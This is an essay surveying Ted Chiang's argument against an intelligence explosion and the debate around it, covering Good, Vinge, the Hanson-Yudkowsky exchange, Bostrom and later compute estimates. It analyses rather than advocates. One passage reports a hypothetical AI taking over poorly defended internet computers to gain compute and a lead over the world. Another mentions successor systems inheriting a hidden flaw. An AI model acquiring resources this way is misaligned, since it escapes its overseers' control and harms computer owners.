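# Ted Chiang's "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" and the intelligence explosion

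## The intelligence explosion argument before Chiang, 1965 to 2020

In his March 2021 New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction author Ted Chiang argued that nobody has given a good reason to expect an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines and leave human intelligence far behind. People still argue about the essay because AI developers now use AI systems for part of their research, and Chiang doubted that such work could become self-reinforcing in this way.

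The intelligence explosion argument was more than fifty years old when Chiang attacked it. The original was a few sentences long, and later writers added claims about how fast the explosion would happen and who would end up dominant.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improved system makes the next improvement. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "the singularity" for the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable. People often treat both terms as synonyms for "intelligence explosion", but they mean different things. Recursive self-improvement could start and then stall without an explosion, and a singularity in Vinge's sense could come from brain implants, without any machine redesigning anything. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems.

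### Good's argument and its gaps

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked beside Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. He set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In steps, it goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
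3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than humans can. Humans designed it, so it can design something better than itself.
4. The better machine is ultraintelligent too, so the same reasoning applies to it, then to its successor, and so on without end.

The second sentence of step 3 is a reconstruction. Good wrote only that the machine could design "even better machines" and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously. The blog post *Good 1964*, on flyingpenguin, reprints the remark.

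Step 1 defines an ultraintelligent machine without showing that anyone can build one, and Chiang would later compare it to St. Anselm's attempt to prove God's existence from a definition. Good had reasons beyond the definition. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI risk, James Barrat recounts that IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network. Good came away thinking that such networks were as likely a route to machine intelligence as programming. He also answered the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied with a guess that if anyone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. He also thought it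 more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000. Nobody did, which suggests that he misjudged the engineering but doesn't affect steps 2 to 4.

Step 3 has a subtler flaw. The definition compares the machine with any one person, but computers are designed by large teams using tools and theories inherited from earlier teams. A machine could outperform each member of such a team and still do worse than the team as a whole. If it also outperformed the team that designed it, it could design a machine as good as itself and probably somewhat better, but the argument doesn't establish how much better.

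The repetition in step 4 leads to an explosion only if the gains stay large enough, and Good gives no reason why they should. If the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on an agreed scale of design ability, and its successors gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never reach 120. If each machine instead scores 10 percent higher than the last, the fiftieth successor scores over 11,000. Both series fit Good's premises. Humans are far behind in both, but only because Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses them.

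Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", as he wrote in a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers.

### Adding speed

Good's steps include no timescale, though an explosion has to be fast. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, argued that progress speeds up when greater-than-human intelligence drives it. Part of that progress will be the creation of still more intelligent entities, so each round should come sooner than the last. He supported this with an analogy. Animals adapt to new problems mostly at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds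 that ran such experiments faster still would have a comparable advantage over us.

Shrinking intervals have a large effect if the gains hold up. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before it, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. With the shrinking gains above, however, the same schedule only makes the machines approach 120 sooner. Vinge's addition makes an explosion faster if there is one, but it doesn't close the gap in step 4.

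Vernor Vinge was more careful than his reputation suggests. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: "awake" computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He also described how the prediction could fail. Hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, and nothing would ever "wake up". He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

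In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing mechanism in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their onomatopoeia for an AI's very sudden rise.) Yudkowsky began by arguing that people have improved nearly everything except their own brains. Science builds on earlier science and tools on earlier tools, but the brain has changed little in structure since people first took up farming. He called the brain a "protected" level because it runs in the background and what it produces does not rewrite it. An AI that could redesign itself, he argued, would have no such protected level.

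Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, one of the posts, put the difference in a pair of equations. If a constant force produces improvement, ability y grows in a straight line with time t:

y = m·t

where m is the rate of return. If the system's own ability is the force that improves it, then the rate of growth depends on the level already reached:

dy/dt = m·y

and the solution is the exponential curve of compound interest, y = e^(m·t). He compared it to the difference between buying the same amount of bonds each year and reinvesting the interest. From this he drew a strong conclusion. A system that loops back on itself in this way will either peter out quickly, because improvements fail to yield further improvements, or run away. A gentle rise at a speed people could follow would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right shape, and he thought that unlikely.

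Yudkowsky's equations do not show that recursive self-improvement would be fast. A reader commented under the post that m can take any value and that the mathematics sets no threshold between slow and fast. At 2 percent a year, the compound-interest equation gives a doubling every 35 years, which is recursive but slow. Yudkowsky granted that real development would have too many jumps and bottlenecks for anyone to predict its course numerically, and said he would stick to qualitative predictions. He had no measured value for m and relied instead on the history of the brain. Over about five million years hominid brains grew roughly fivefold, and natural selection did not seem to need exponentially more time for each further step in ability. That is some evidence that returns do not collapse before human intelligence is reached. It does not show whether they hold beyond that point, for a designer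 that works quite differently from natural selection.

### One system or many contributors

Yudkowsky also thought that a single AI could get far ahead of everyone else, partly by acquiring more compute. An AI that was improving itself slowly might take over poorly defended computers across the internet or rent more machines. Even if 10,000 times the compute made it only ten times faster at improving itself, every later improvement would run on the larger base. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until it goes critical. He expected the sharpest jump when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the textbook.

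The other part was his view that one large mind can do what many smaller ones together cannot. Four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, he wrote, and a thousand scientists who read one another's papers cannot match one mind that has read them all and can connect their contents directly. He thought people solve big problems in large groups because they have no way to build one big person. In a live debate in 2011, he adopted someone else's phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", for a scenario in which a small team adds a few deep insights to what is already public and the result surpasses the rest of the world.

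Hanson asked what it would take to believe that a company could improve itself as the intelligence explosion argument says a machine could. He imagined a firm called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools that in turn improve one another, keep the gains to itself, and eventually dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, assembled a skilled team, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. It had not become strikingly productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually accumulate across a large community of builders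 and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because the mouse did not make Engelbart's brain any better at inventing the next tool. The distinction is fair, but it does not refute Hanson's explanation, because an AI that rewrites itself in a basement still has to get those thousands of small insights from somewhere.

Hanson's position fit the historical record better. Yudkowsky ranked changes to the improving process itself far above ordinary inventions, which implies that the arrival of human culture should have raised growth much more than farming or industry did. Hanson replied that the three jumps look similar in size. He also doubted that writing, which Yudkowsky had suggested as one such change to the process, could have brought about farming, since few people could write and what they wrote was little help in growing crops. Farming and industry also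 gave their pioneers a smaller lead than earlier transitions had, which Hanson attributed mainly to rivals learning what the leader was doing and copying it. But Yudkowsky was talking about a kind of system that had never existed, so history can make his prediction look unusual but can't refute it.

Hanson allowed for rapid change. Yudkowsky took Hanson's extrapolation from past jumps to imply a world economy that doubles every month. Hanson disputed that one small project would bring this about alone, but he called even that a small chance worth having people work on.

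The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought both of Yudkowsky's claims to many more readers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom distinguished takeoffs that last decades from ones that last days, and argued that a fast one would probably give the leading project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. This argument had important implications for policy. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in a review also titled *Superintelligence*, read Bostrom as wanting to regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small group of government-approved researchers.

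Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be software copies of human brains, but machine learning advanced much faster than brain copying did, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano restated the case for gradual change without the brain copies. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that AI which improves itself only moderately well will come before AI which does so brilliantly, and that people will already be using the earlier kind. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, and he accepted that AI which develops better AI would lead to runaway growth. By the end of the 2010s, the best-known dispute in this circle was about how suddenly an explosion would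 come, and whether Good's step 4 holds at all got less attention.

### Chiang's first essay on AI, and the replies

Some sceptics criticised the whole idea, including the AI researcher François Chollet, whose 2017 essay drew a reply from Yudkowsky. Chiang joined the argument in December 2017 from a different background. He is best known for his short stories, one of which became the 2016 film *Arrival*, and has also worked as a freelance technical writer in the software industry.

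Chiang's first essay on the subject, "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear", appeared on BuzzFeed. He observed that the superintelligent AI in these warnings pursues one goal without limit and ignores everything else people value, and that this also fairly describes a corporation pursuing profit. He suggested that technology billionaires feared such a machine because it behaved as they did, and wrote that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

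Alexander replied in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He agreed that corporations and superintelligent machines would both be powerful optimizers that do not pursue the full range of human values. In Chiang's place, he would have gone on to explain optimization processes in general, which also include evolution and electoral politics. But he objected that Chiang treated the likeness as a reason to dismiss the machines. He argued that a fusion power plant resembles a star in many ways, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible.

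Alexander, a psychiatrist, was equally critical of the diagnosis of projection. He argued that a determined interpreter can find such a pattern anywhere, and offered a few of his own, including the theory that physicists believe in black holes because star physicists suck up all the university funding. He traced the worry to Bostrom and Yudkowsky rather than Silicon Valley, and noted that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking had endorsed it before the billionaires did. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who admires Chiang's fiction, agreed with Alexander in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018). He called it a non sequitur to conclude that only capitalism is a real danger because only capitalism exists so far.

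Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed Chiang's point. They said Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only as a way to discuss it. They were partly right, but that doesn't make the inference about machines sound. Others noticed that Alexander had given almost no argument for worrying about AI. When one of them raised this, he answered that he would respond if Chiang ever made an "object level argument", meaning one about the machines themselves.

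That dispute was about whether a machine's resemblance to a corporation tells us anything about the danger from machines. Neither side addressed the steps in Good's argument, so Alexander's reply, though sound, doesn't help rebut Chiang's 2021 essay. By then Chiang had turned from the psychology of billionaires to the argument itself.

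## Chiang's case that a mind or program cannot keep improving itself, and the replies

### Defining a machine into existence

Chiang's New Yorker essay opens with St. Anselm's eleventh-century argument that God must exist. Anselm defined God as the greatest being we can imagine and reasoned that a God who didn't exist would be less great than one who did. Critics reply that nobody can define a being into existence. Chiang thinks Good's argument has the same fault. It relies mostly on its definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which people accept because it sounds reasonable.

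The comparison with Anselm is only partly right. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does give no reason to expect one. But Anselm concludes that something exists, whereas Good's later steps only describe what would follow if someone built the machine, so a person can accept them and still believe that nobody ever will.

Chiang does draw attention to how much Good's definition requires. A machine that surpasses people in all intellectual activities surpasses them at AI research, so people would first have to build a machine better at AI research than they are, and Good's argument starts only after that. The definition also requires more than the argument needs, since a machine that was brilliant at AI research could start the process just as well even if it were hopeless at poetry.

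Chiang concedes that none of his arguments proves an intelligence explosion impossible, and he doubts that anyone could prove this. He says the question is what counts as "good justification for belief", and that Anselm's critics aren't trying to disprove God either. But by the end of the essay he predicts that human intelligence will never be left far behind, and that prediction needs more support than a lack of good arguments on the other side.

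Few people answered the essay directly. A developer who writes as cowtrix did so point by point in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*. Jetse de Vries (2021), in *Until Its Time Comes*, agreed with most of Chiang's arguments but thought the essay failed because of one simple assumption. Most of the other useful replies were addressed to other sceptics or written before 2021.

### The IQ ladder

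Chiang asks what recursive self-improvement would look like in people. He measures intelligence by IQ, though he doesn't endorse it, because he thinks believers in an explosion assume that one number can capture intelligence. In an explosion, a person with an IQ of 300 would work out how to raise someone else from 300 to 350. That person would then solve the harder problem of raising someone from 350 to 400, and so on. If intelligence worked like this, he argues, we should already see successes at lower IQs, where the problems are easier. Yet nobody with an IQ of 130 or 160 has raised anyone from 70 to 100, or made an animal more intelligent. He allows that the ability might only start at 300. Even then, a person at 300 might be able to raise others only to 200, which would be an amazing achievement but would not lead to further improvement.

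Let f(x) be the level of the best mind that a mind of level x can make. Real IQ scores compare people with the rest of the population and mean very little at 300, so the numbers here are only labels. In Chiang's plateau, f(300) = 200, so the process never starts. It can start only if f(x) is greater than x, and even then there may be no explosion, because the gains may shrink. Each row of the table begins at 300 with a first gain of 50.

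| How the gain changes | f(x) | After 3 rounds | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each round | x + (400 − x)/2 | 387.5 | 399.9 | just under 400 |
| Stays at 50 | x + 50 | 450 | 800 | 1,300 |
| Grows with x | 7x/6 | 476 | 1,401 | 6,547 |

As with Good's machines, growth levels off if each round of improvement adds less than the last. If each round adds more, the result is an explosion unless the rounds slow down a lot. If each round adds the same amount, growth is steady and becomes an explosion only if the rounds keep getting shorter.

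Cowtrix objected that steps of 50 points make the process look harder than it is. A teacher at 300 may not be able to produce a student at 350, but a student at 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps would reach 350. This works only if the later steps are as easy as the first.

Chiang's evidence about people with low IQs is also weaker than it looks, because people do raise other people's IQs by sending them to school. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 42 datasets with over 600,000 participants and found that an extra year of education adds roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so the analysis relied on studies that could separate the effect of schooling on intelligence from the effect of intelligence on schooling. One used a Norwegian reform of the 1960s that added two years of compulsory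 schooling at different times in different municipalities. Each extra year raised men's IQ scores, measured when they entered military service, by about 3.7 points.

Schooling is not recursive, though, because a pupil who gains points at school doesn't become able to give the next pupil a larger gain. The estimated gains were 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for a year of higher education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect of higher education on intelligence* (2024) found that the gain from higher education is even smaller after allowing for measurement error.

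A better reply is that brains are a poor guide to software. Every day, programmers copy a program, change one part, run both versions on the same problems and keep the better one, which nobody can do with a brain. People have also made machines that beat their makers at particular skills. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which the engineers who built it could not have done themselves.

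None of this rules out a plateau. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *AI self-improvement is possible*, argues against one, though it doesn't mention Chiang. Like Yudkowsky in 2008, it argues from evolution that returns don't seem to diminish around the human level. It also argues that children improve themselves from below that level. They learn to walk more slowly than other animals do, supposedly because their brains use simple systems to build more capable ones. A reader suggested instead that babies are born with unfinished brains because a bigger head would make birth deadly. Even on the post's account, children end up at roughly their parents' level, generation after generation, which looks much like a plateau.

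### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The ladder treats intelligence as one quantity. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this is a mistake, and debated it with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a post on Aaronson's blog. Neither was discussing Chiang. Pinker accepts IQ as a measure of differences among people, but compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines may also have better sound systems, but nobody can learn from this how an engine works or how to build a "supervehicle". He also pointed out that simple programs could already beat people at parts of an IQ test in the 1970s, and that this ability doesn't help with curing cancer.

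Aaronson answered that we would recognise superintelligence if we saw it. It might stand to the mathematician John von Neumann, in understanding and insight, as von Neumann stood to an average person. He imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who doubts that one device could ever play music, store books and do difficult calculations, because no single "superpower" could produce such different abilities. The sceptic would have been right to warn engineers that each task was hard and wrong to call the device incoherent. Pinker has not come round. In November 2026 he was defending his scepticism against Scott Alexander in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

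Pinker is right that nobody can extrapolate IQ to machines, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require that. The x in f(x) can stand for a single skill, the ability to make better AI systems, whatever other skills come with it. Good's conclusion that people would be far behind in everything requires more than improvement in that one skill.

### Understanding and "intelligence knobs"

Chiang also doubts whether any mind could understand itself well enough to improve itself. His example is *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Scientists have sequenced its genome and mapped every connection between those neurons, but they still don't completely understand its behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Chiang suspects that we will need most of them to understand the worm's 302.

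Chiang is still right about the worm. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, wrote that many of its neurons have unknown functions, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) calls the relationship between its wiring, activity and behaviour unresolved. But a shortage of brainpower is not the only reason for these gaps. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons with light and recorded how others responded, for 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also signal to one another outside the mapped connections, so even much cleverer scientists couldn't have worked them out from the wiring diagram.

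Researchers can also predict parts of the worm's behaviour without fully understanding it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes artificial neural networks that forecast the worm's neural activity for about 20 seconds. The model in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts its movements from recordings of its neurons. These predictions show that useful knowledge of a nervous system can come well before a complete explanation, though nobody has used them to make a worm smarter.

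Some believers in an intelligence explosion go further and say that people can improve an intelligent system without understanding it. Chiang takes this to mean that minds have hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone could find, and he doesn't see many good candidates. He discusses one, faster hardware, but doubts that an average programmer would invent a smarter AI even with a hundred years to work on it.

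Cowtrix suggested a better candidate, which is using more compute to train a larger network instead of running the same one faster. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the year before Chiang's essay, kept most of the design of its predecessor GPT-2 but had over a hundred times as many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It could do many things that GPT-2 couldn't, and nobody could explain in detail how it did them. More training data has a similar effect, so Chiang was wrong about the knobs even on the evidence available when he wrote.

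Training a larger network is not by itself recursive self-improvement, however. OpenAI's staff made that decision and its investors paid for it, and GPT-3 played no part in its own design. The process becomes recursive only if the smarter system makes the next improvement cheaper or larger, say by designing better chips or finding training methods that get more out of the same compute. If each equal gain requires ten times as much compute as the last, the system has to become very good at this just to keep improving at the same rate.

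In principle, even speed alone can lead to more speed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagined chip designers who run as software on the chips they design. Suppose chip speeds double for every eighteen months that the designers experience. Each doubling then takes half as much calendar time as the one before, which would give Vinge's shrinking intervals a mechanism, at least until the chips reached physical limits. Yudkowsky didn't think this would happen, and he had to assume robots that speed up along with the designers, because faster thinking alone doesn't speed up the building of a chip factory. He also thought that considering only faster minds avoids the interesting question of what better minds could do.

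### The compiler that compiles itself

Chiang's compiler argument is the best in this half of the essay because it describes a program that does improve itself and then stops. A programmer has a slow compiler, CompilerZero, which also produces slow programs. The programmer writes the source code for a better compiler and compiles it with CompilerZero. The result, CompilerOne, produces fast programs because it contains the programmer's new methods, but it runs slowly because CompilerZero generated its machine code. The programmer then uses CompilerOne to compile its own source code. This produces CompilerTwo, which runs fast and also produces fast programs.

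If CompilerTwo then compiles the same source code, the result is another copy of CompilerTwo rather than a CompilerThree. The source code has not changed, and a compiler is meant to make a program run faster without changing what it does. CompilerOne and CompilerTwo therefore follow the same instructions and produce the same output, though CompilerTwo produces it faster.

Yudkowsky had made the same point thirteen years earlier, in the 2008 post *Recursion, Magic*, and had found an exception to it. Suppose a compiler searches for possible speedups and stops when its time runs out. A faster version gets through more of the search, so its output is better than the last one. If the first round makes the compiler 20 percent faster and gains are proportional to the amount of searching, the next version is 24 percent faster than the original, then 24.8 percent, and so on towards 25 percent. In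 the notation above, with x as speed, f(x) = 1 + 0.2x, and improvement stops where f(x) = x, at 1.25. If the coefficient were 1 instead of 0.2, there would be no such level, and the compiler would keep getting faster. Whether a self-improving program stalls or keeps getting faster therefore depends on the coefficient, which someone has to measure.

He also proposed telling the two apart by raising the system's level from outside and seeing whether it then improves faster. CompilerTwo fails this test because, on a computer a hundred times faster, it only produces the same CompilerTwo sooner. Yudkowsky expected Intel's engineers to do little better. He guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, they would need perhaps seventeen months instead of eighteen to develop the next generation of chips. A reader objected that nobody could design modern chips without modern computers to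 simulate them.

Compilers are an easy example for Chiang, since a compiler never changes its own source code. EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built around 1980, came closer to doing that. It worked from rules of thumb, including rules for inventing and changing rules, which could apply to themselves. For example, it started with "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". EURISKO won a championship in a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Its progress then stalled, even though Lenat helped prune its rules. Yudkowsky thought it stalled because it lacked the abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search. Chiang doesn't mention EURISKO, but it supports him better than compilers do. So does Hall (2007), who reported in *Self-improving AI* that attempts to build a system that improves itself indefinitely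 had failed for half a century, and that the idea had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy".

The obvious reply is that an AI that can do research differs from CompilerTwo because it can write new source code, so in Chiang's story it would replace the programmer as well as the compiler. AISafety.info's *Is recursive self-improvement possible?* names Chiang as a prominent sceptic and gives a similar answer. Today's AI systems are neural networks with billions of learned numbers, called weights. It may be very hard for a system to improve itself by editing the weights one at a time, but it can instead rewrite the code that people wrote to lay out the network and collect the training data, and then train a successor. The weights correspond to the compiler's machine code, and the training code corresponds to the compiler's source code.

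Compiling a program usually takes minutes, whereas training a leading AI system takes weeks or months and a great deal of money, and nobody can be sure how good the result will be until it exists. AISafety.info acknowledges the view that self-improvement may be too expensive with networks of this kind. Defenders reply that AI research has changed its approach radically before, and that another such change might make self-improvement much cheaper. That could happen, but nobody has found such a method yet. For systems like the current ones, the time and money needed to test each change limit how quickly one round of improvement can follow another.

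Cowtrix liked the compiler comparison for a different reason. A compiler can carry a hidden flaw that it inserts into every new compiler it builds, even when the source code looks clean, and an AI system might pass a flaw to its successors in the same way. This is a good reason to worry about self-improving AI, but it doesn't bear on whether the improvement would continue.

Chiang's remaining point was that compilers had improved enormously since the 1960s and people had made all of those improvements. That was true in 2021, but people no longer do all of this work. Carlini (2026), in *We Tasked Claude-4.6-Opus Using Agent Teams to Build a C Compiler*, described handing most of the job of building a compiler to AI agents. The compiler argument shows that a program can't get better by running the same instructions again, but it doesn't show how far a program would get by writing new ones.

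### Optimising for generality

Chiang uses compilers again to argue that the more general a compiler is, the less well it optimises. The more programmers know about what a program is for, the better they can optimise it. Halide is a language only for image processing, so its compiler can match or beat machine code written by hand. But Halide lacks the features needed to write a compiler, so a Halide compiler can't compile itself. General-purpose compilers can compile themselves, but they have trouble matching human programmers.

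Chiang sees the same trade-off in AI. Designers of programs that play chess or "Jeopardy!" know what to optimise because they know what inputs the program will receive and what outputs it should return, but a designer who has no idea what inputs to expect doesn't know what to optimise. Chiang allows that some improvement is possible, but says an intelligence explosion implies "essentially no limit" to it. He asks for arguments that don't rest on success at specialised tasks.

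His examples have dated badly. The same language model now writes software, translates and answers trivia questions, and its developers didn't have to know in advance which of these a user would want. In *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, first published in 2017, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued that adapting a network or an organism to one kind of problem makes it worse at others. In the current version he quotes Chiang's IQ argument and says he isn't really convinced by it, but he shares the doubts about generality. In a later note he makes a similar concession, that single AI agents can do well at many tasks, and says he now expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

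Hoel drew on the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that an algorithm that does better on one class of problems does worse on another. The theorems hold across all possible problems, counted equally, and Hoel admits that this limits their use. So he proposed a looser principle based on evolution, that no organism could stand heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. A reader replied that people are still better than lizards at a huge range of problems. There may be a boundary where every gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but people could be far from it. The reader added that the speed of light limits every machine, but machines can still be very fast by human standards.

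This is also the right answer to Chiang. Good said that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, which requires the limit on intelligence to be well above us, but not infinite. Cowtrix thought the limit could be a few orders of magnitude above us. Aaronson, replying to Pinker, gave reasons to doubt that brains are near it. The birth canal limits their size, they have to be portable and run on little energy, and they didn't evolve to do algebraic number theory. AISafety.info adds that an AI could become too capable to control after fairly modest improvements, long before it reached any limit. But a high limit doesn't mean that anything will reach it. In the first row of the table, the minds stall just below 400, and would do so even if physics allowed a million.

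The Halide example also leaves out specialisation in AI research, which is the kind that matters most here. A Halide compiler can never work on itself, because an image-processing language is useless for writing compilers. An AI system that specialises in AI research can work on systems like itself, so it could give up a good deal of generality and still design its successor.

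## Chiang's case that progress comes from whole societies, and the replies

### Cognitive tools

Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement happens in civilisation as a whole rather than in any single mind. He argues that people born ten thousand years ago could learn as well as people born today, but they lacked the inventions made since then, many of which help us think. Arabic numerals, for example, make multiplication much easier than Roman ones do. He calls such inventions cognitive tools, and people use the ones they have to invent better ones.

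Chiang argues that a cognitive tool doesn't make its user more intelligent. Someone with a wrench will tighten a bolt better than someone with pliers, but to find out who is stronger we have to give them the same tool. Newton must already have been extremely intelligent to invent calculus, he says, and wasn't its main beneficiary. Other people used it to solve problems they couldn't solve before, and their successors built more powerful mathematics on it.

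The distinction between being smarter and being better equipped holds for people because the brain stays much the same whatever tools it uses. It is less clear for software. A program that finds a better way to search for proofs can write the method into its next version, and it is then hard to say whether it has become smarter or only better equipped. An intelligence explosion could happen either way. People would keep up only if they could use the same equipment, and although most could learn some calculus, they can't add a hundred billion parameters to their brains.

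### A hundred years in a room

Chiang uses this account of progress against the idea that faster hardware would be enough. He imagines a program as capable as an average human programmer, running a hundred times faster, so that it does a century of work in a year. He generously lets it write and debug 1,000 lines of code a day:

1,000 × 365 × 100 = 36.5 million lines

Windows XP supposedly had 45 million lines of code, so after a hundred years the program would have written most of an operating system. Designing an AI smarter than itself would take a breakthrough in AI research, and an average programmer might never make one, even with unlimited time.

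Chiang also doesn't think starting with a genius would help much. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953 and remained active for decades, but other people invented DNA sequencing and the polymerase chain reaction, which made DNA synthesis affordable. Chiang expects that AI versions of the two men, running at a hundred times normal speed, would achieve less than the world's molecular biologists did. The example slightly understates Crick's later work. In 1961 he helped show that cells read the genetic code three letters at a time, but he did so with colleagues in a busy Cambridge laboratory, which still supports Chiang's view that scientists need other scientists. Hanson had explained Engelbart's failure in a similar way.

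In *Until Its Time Comes*, Jetse de Vries agreed that civilisation is what improves itself, but he rejected the assumption that an AI would be shut in a locked room. As far as he knew, no AI researcher would cut a program off from the world, because that wouldn't work. Search engines learn constantly from the people who use them, and neural networks take in data from any available source. He expected researchers and AI systems to go on improving AI together.

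His objection is fair, and language models have made it stronger. A model trained on much of what people have written starts out with calculus and Arabic numerals, and it can read new papers as they appear. Even Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" begins with everything already public. De Vries still thought computers wouldn't make themselves smarter, because they lacked consciousness and flexible language, though the part about language looks weaker now. Cowtrix answered the rest of Chiang's essay in detail but said only that its discussion of society was "some interesting stuff".

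### Recruiting physicists and copying them

Chiang then asks whether AI programs could replace all those people, so that an explosion happens among machines, and faster than it does among us. He answers "possibly". This is a big concession, because it leaves him objecting mostly to the resources this would require.

The surest method, he says, would be to duplicate all of civilisation in software, with eight billion human-equivalent AIs. Since that is probably too expensive, he looks for the smallest part of civilisation that would do. His example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He says it needed the combined populations of the United States and Europe to recruit enough scientists. Only one person in several thousand can earn a PhD in physics, so it might take several thousand human-equivalent AIs to get one physicist. Matching all human innovation might take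 nearly the full eight billion.

This is the weakest step in the essay. Projects recruit from large populations because nobody can copy a physicist. If the US Army could have copied Enrico Fermi, it wouldn't have had to search two continents for physicists as good as him. A company that has trained one AI system to the level of a good physicist can run as many copies as its computers can handle, without first creating thousands of mediocre systems.

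The number of copies could be very large, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that the computers needed to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. Under the scaling rule they use, a developer with 100 times the training compute should make the model only ten times larger, so it could run ten times as many copies of the new model as it could of the old one.

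Eth and Davidson also note that counting copies of an AI can overstate how much work they do. The first systems that match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computing to do what an expert does in one second. If so, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. That would support Chiang's argument for a while, but Eth and Davidson expect the computing needed to fall quickly, since they estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months.

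A better defence of Chiang is that copies may think alike. A thousand Fermis would share the same blind spots, whereas Chiang's scientists are useful to one another partly because they have learned different things. Developers can give copies different instructions, data or further training, but this may not replace the variety among people. Copies also can't help with work that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in an economic model of AI research by separating two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency gets more AI research out of the same chips, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement one another, so if people still have to do a few of them, those few can delay the rest.

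### The same dispute in 2017

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, made a similar argument about civilisation before Chiang did, in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that nobody could build a superhuman AI alone. If one ever exists, civilisation will have built it over a very long time, using books, mathematics, computers and the work of countless people. He concluded that such an AI would be no more able to design its own successor than any one of us is. Chollet also thought that science advances at a steady pace however much people invest in it, whereas Chiang thinks innovation is speeding up.

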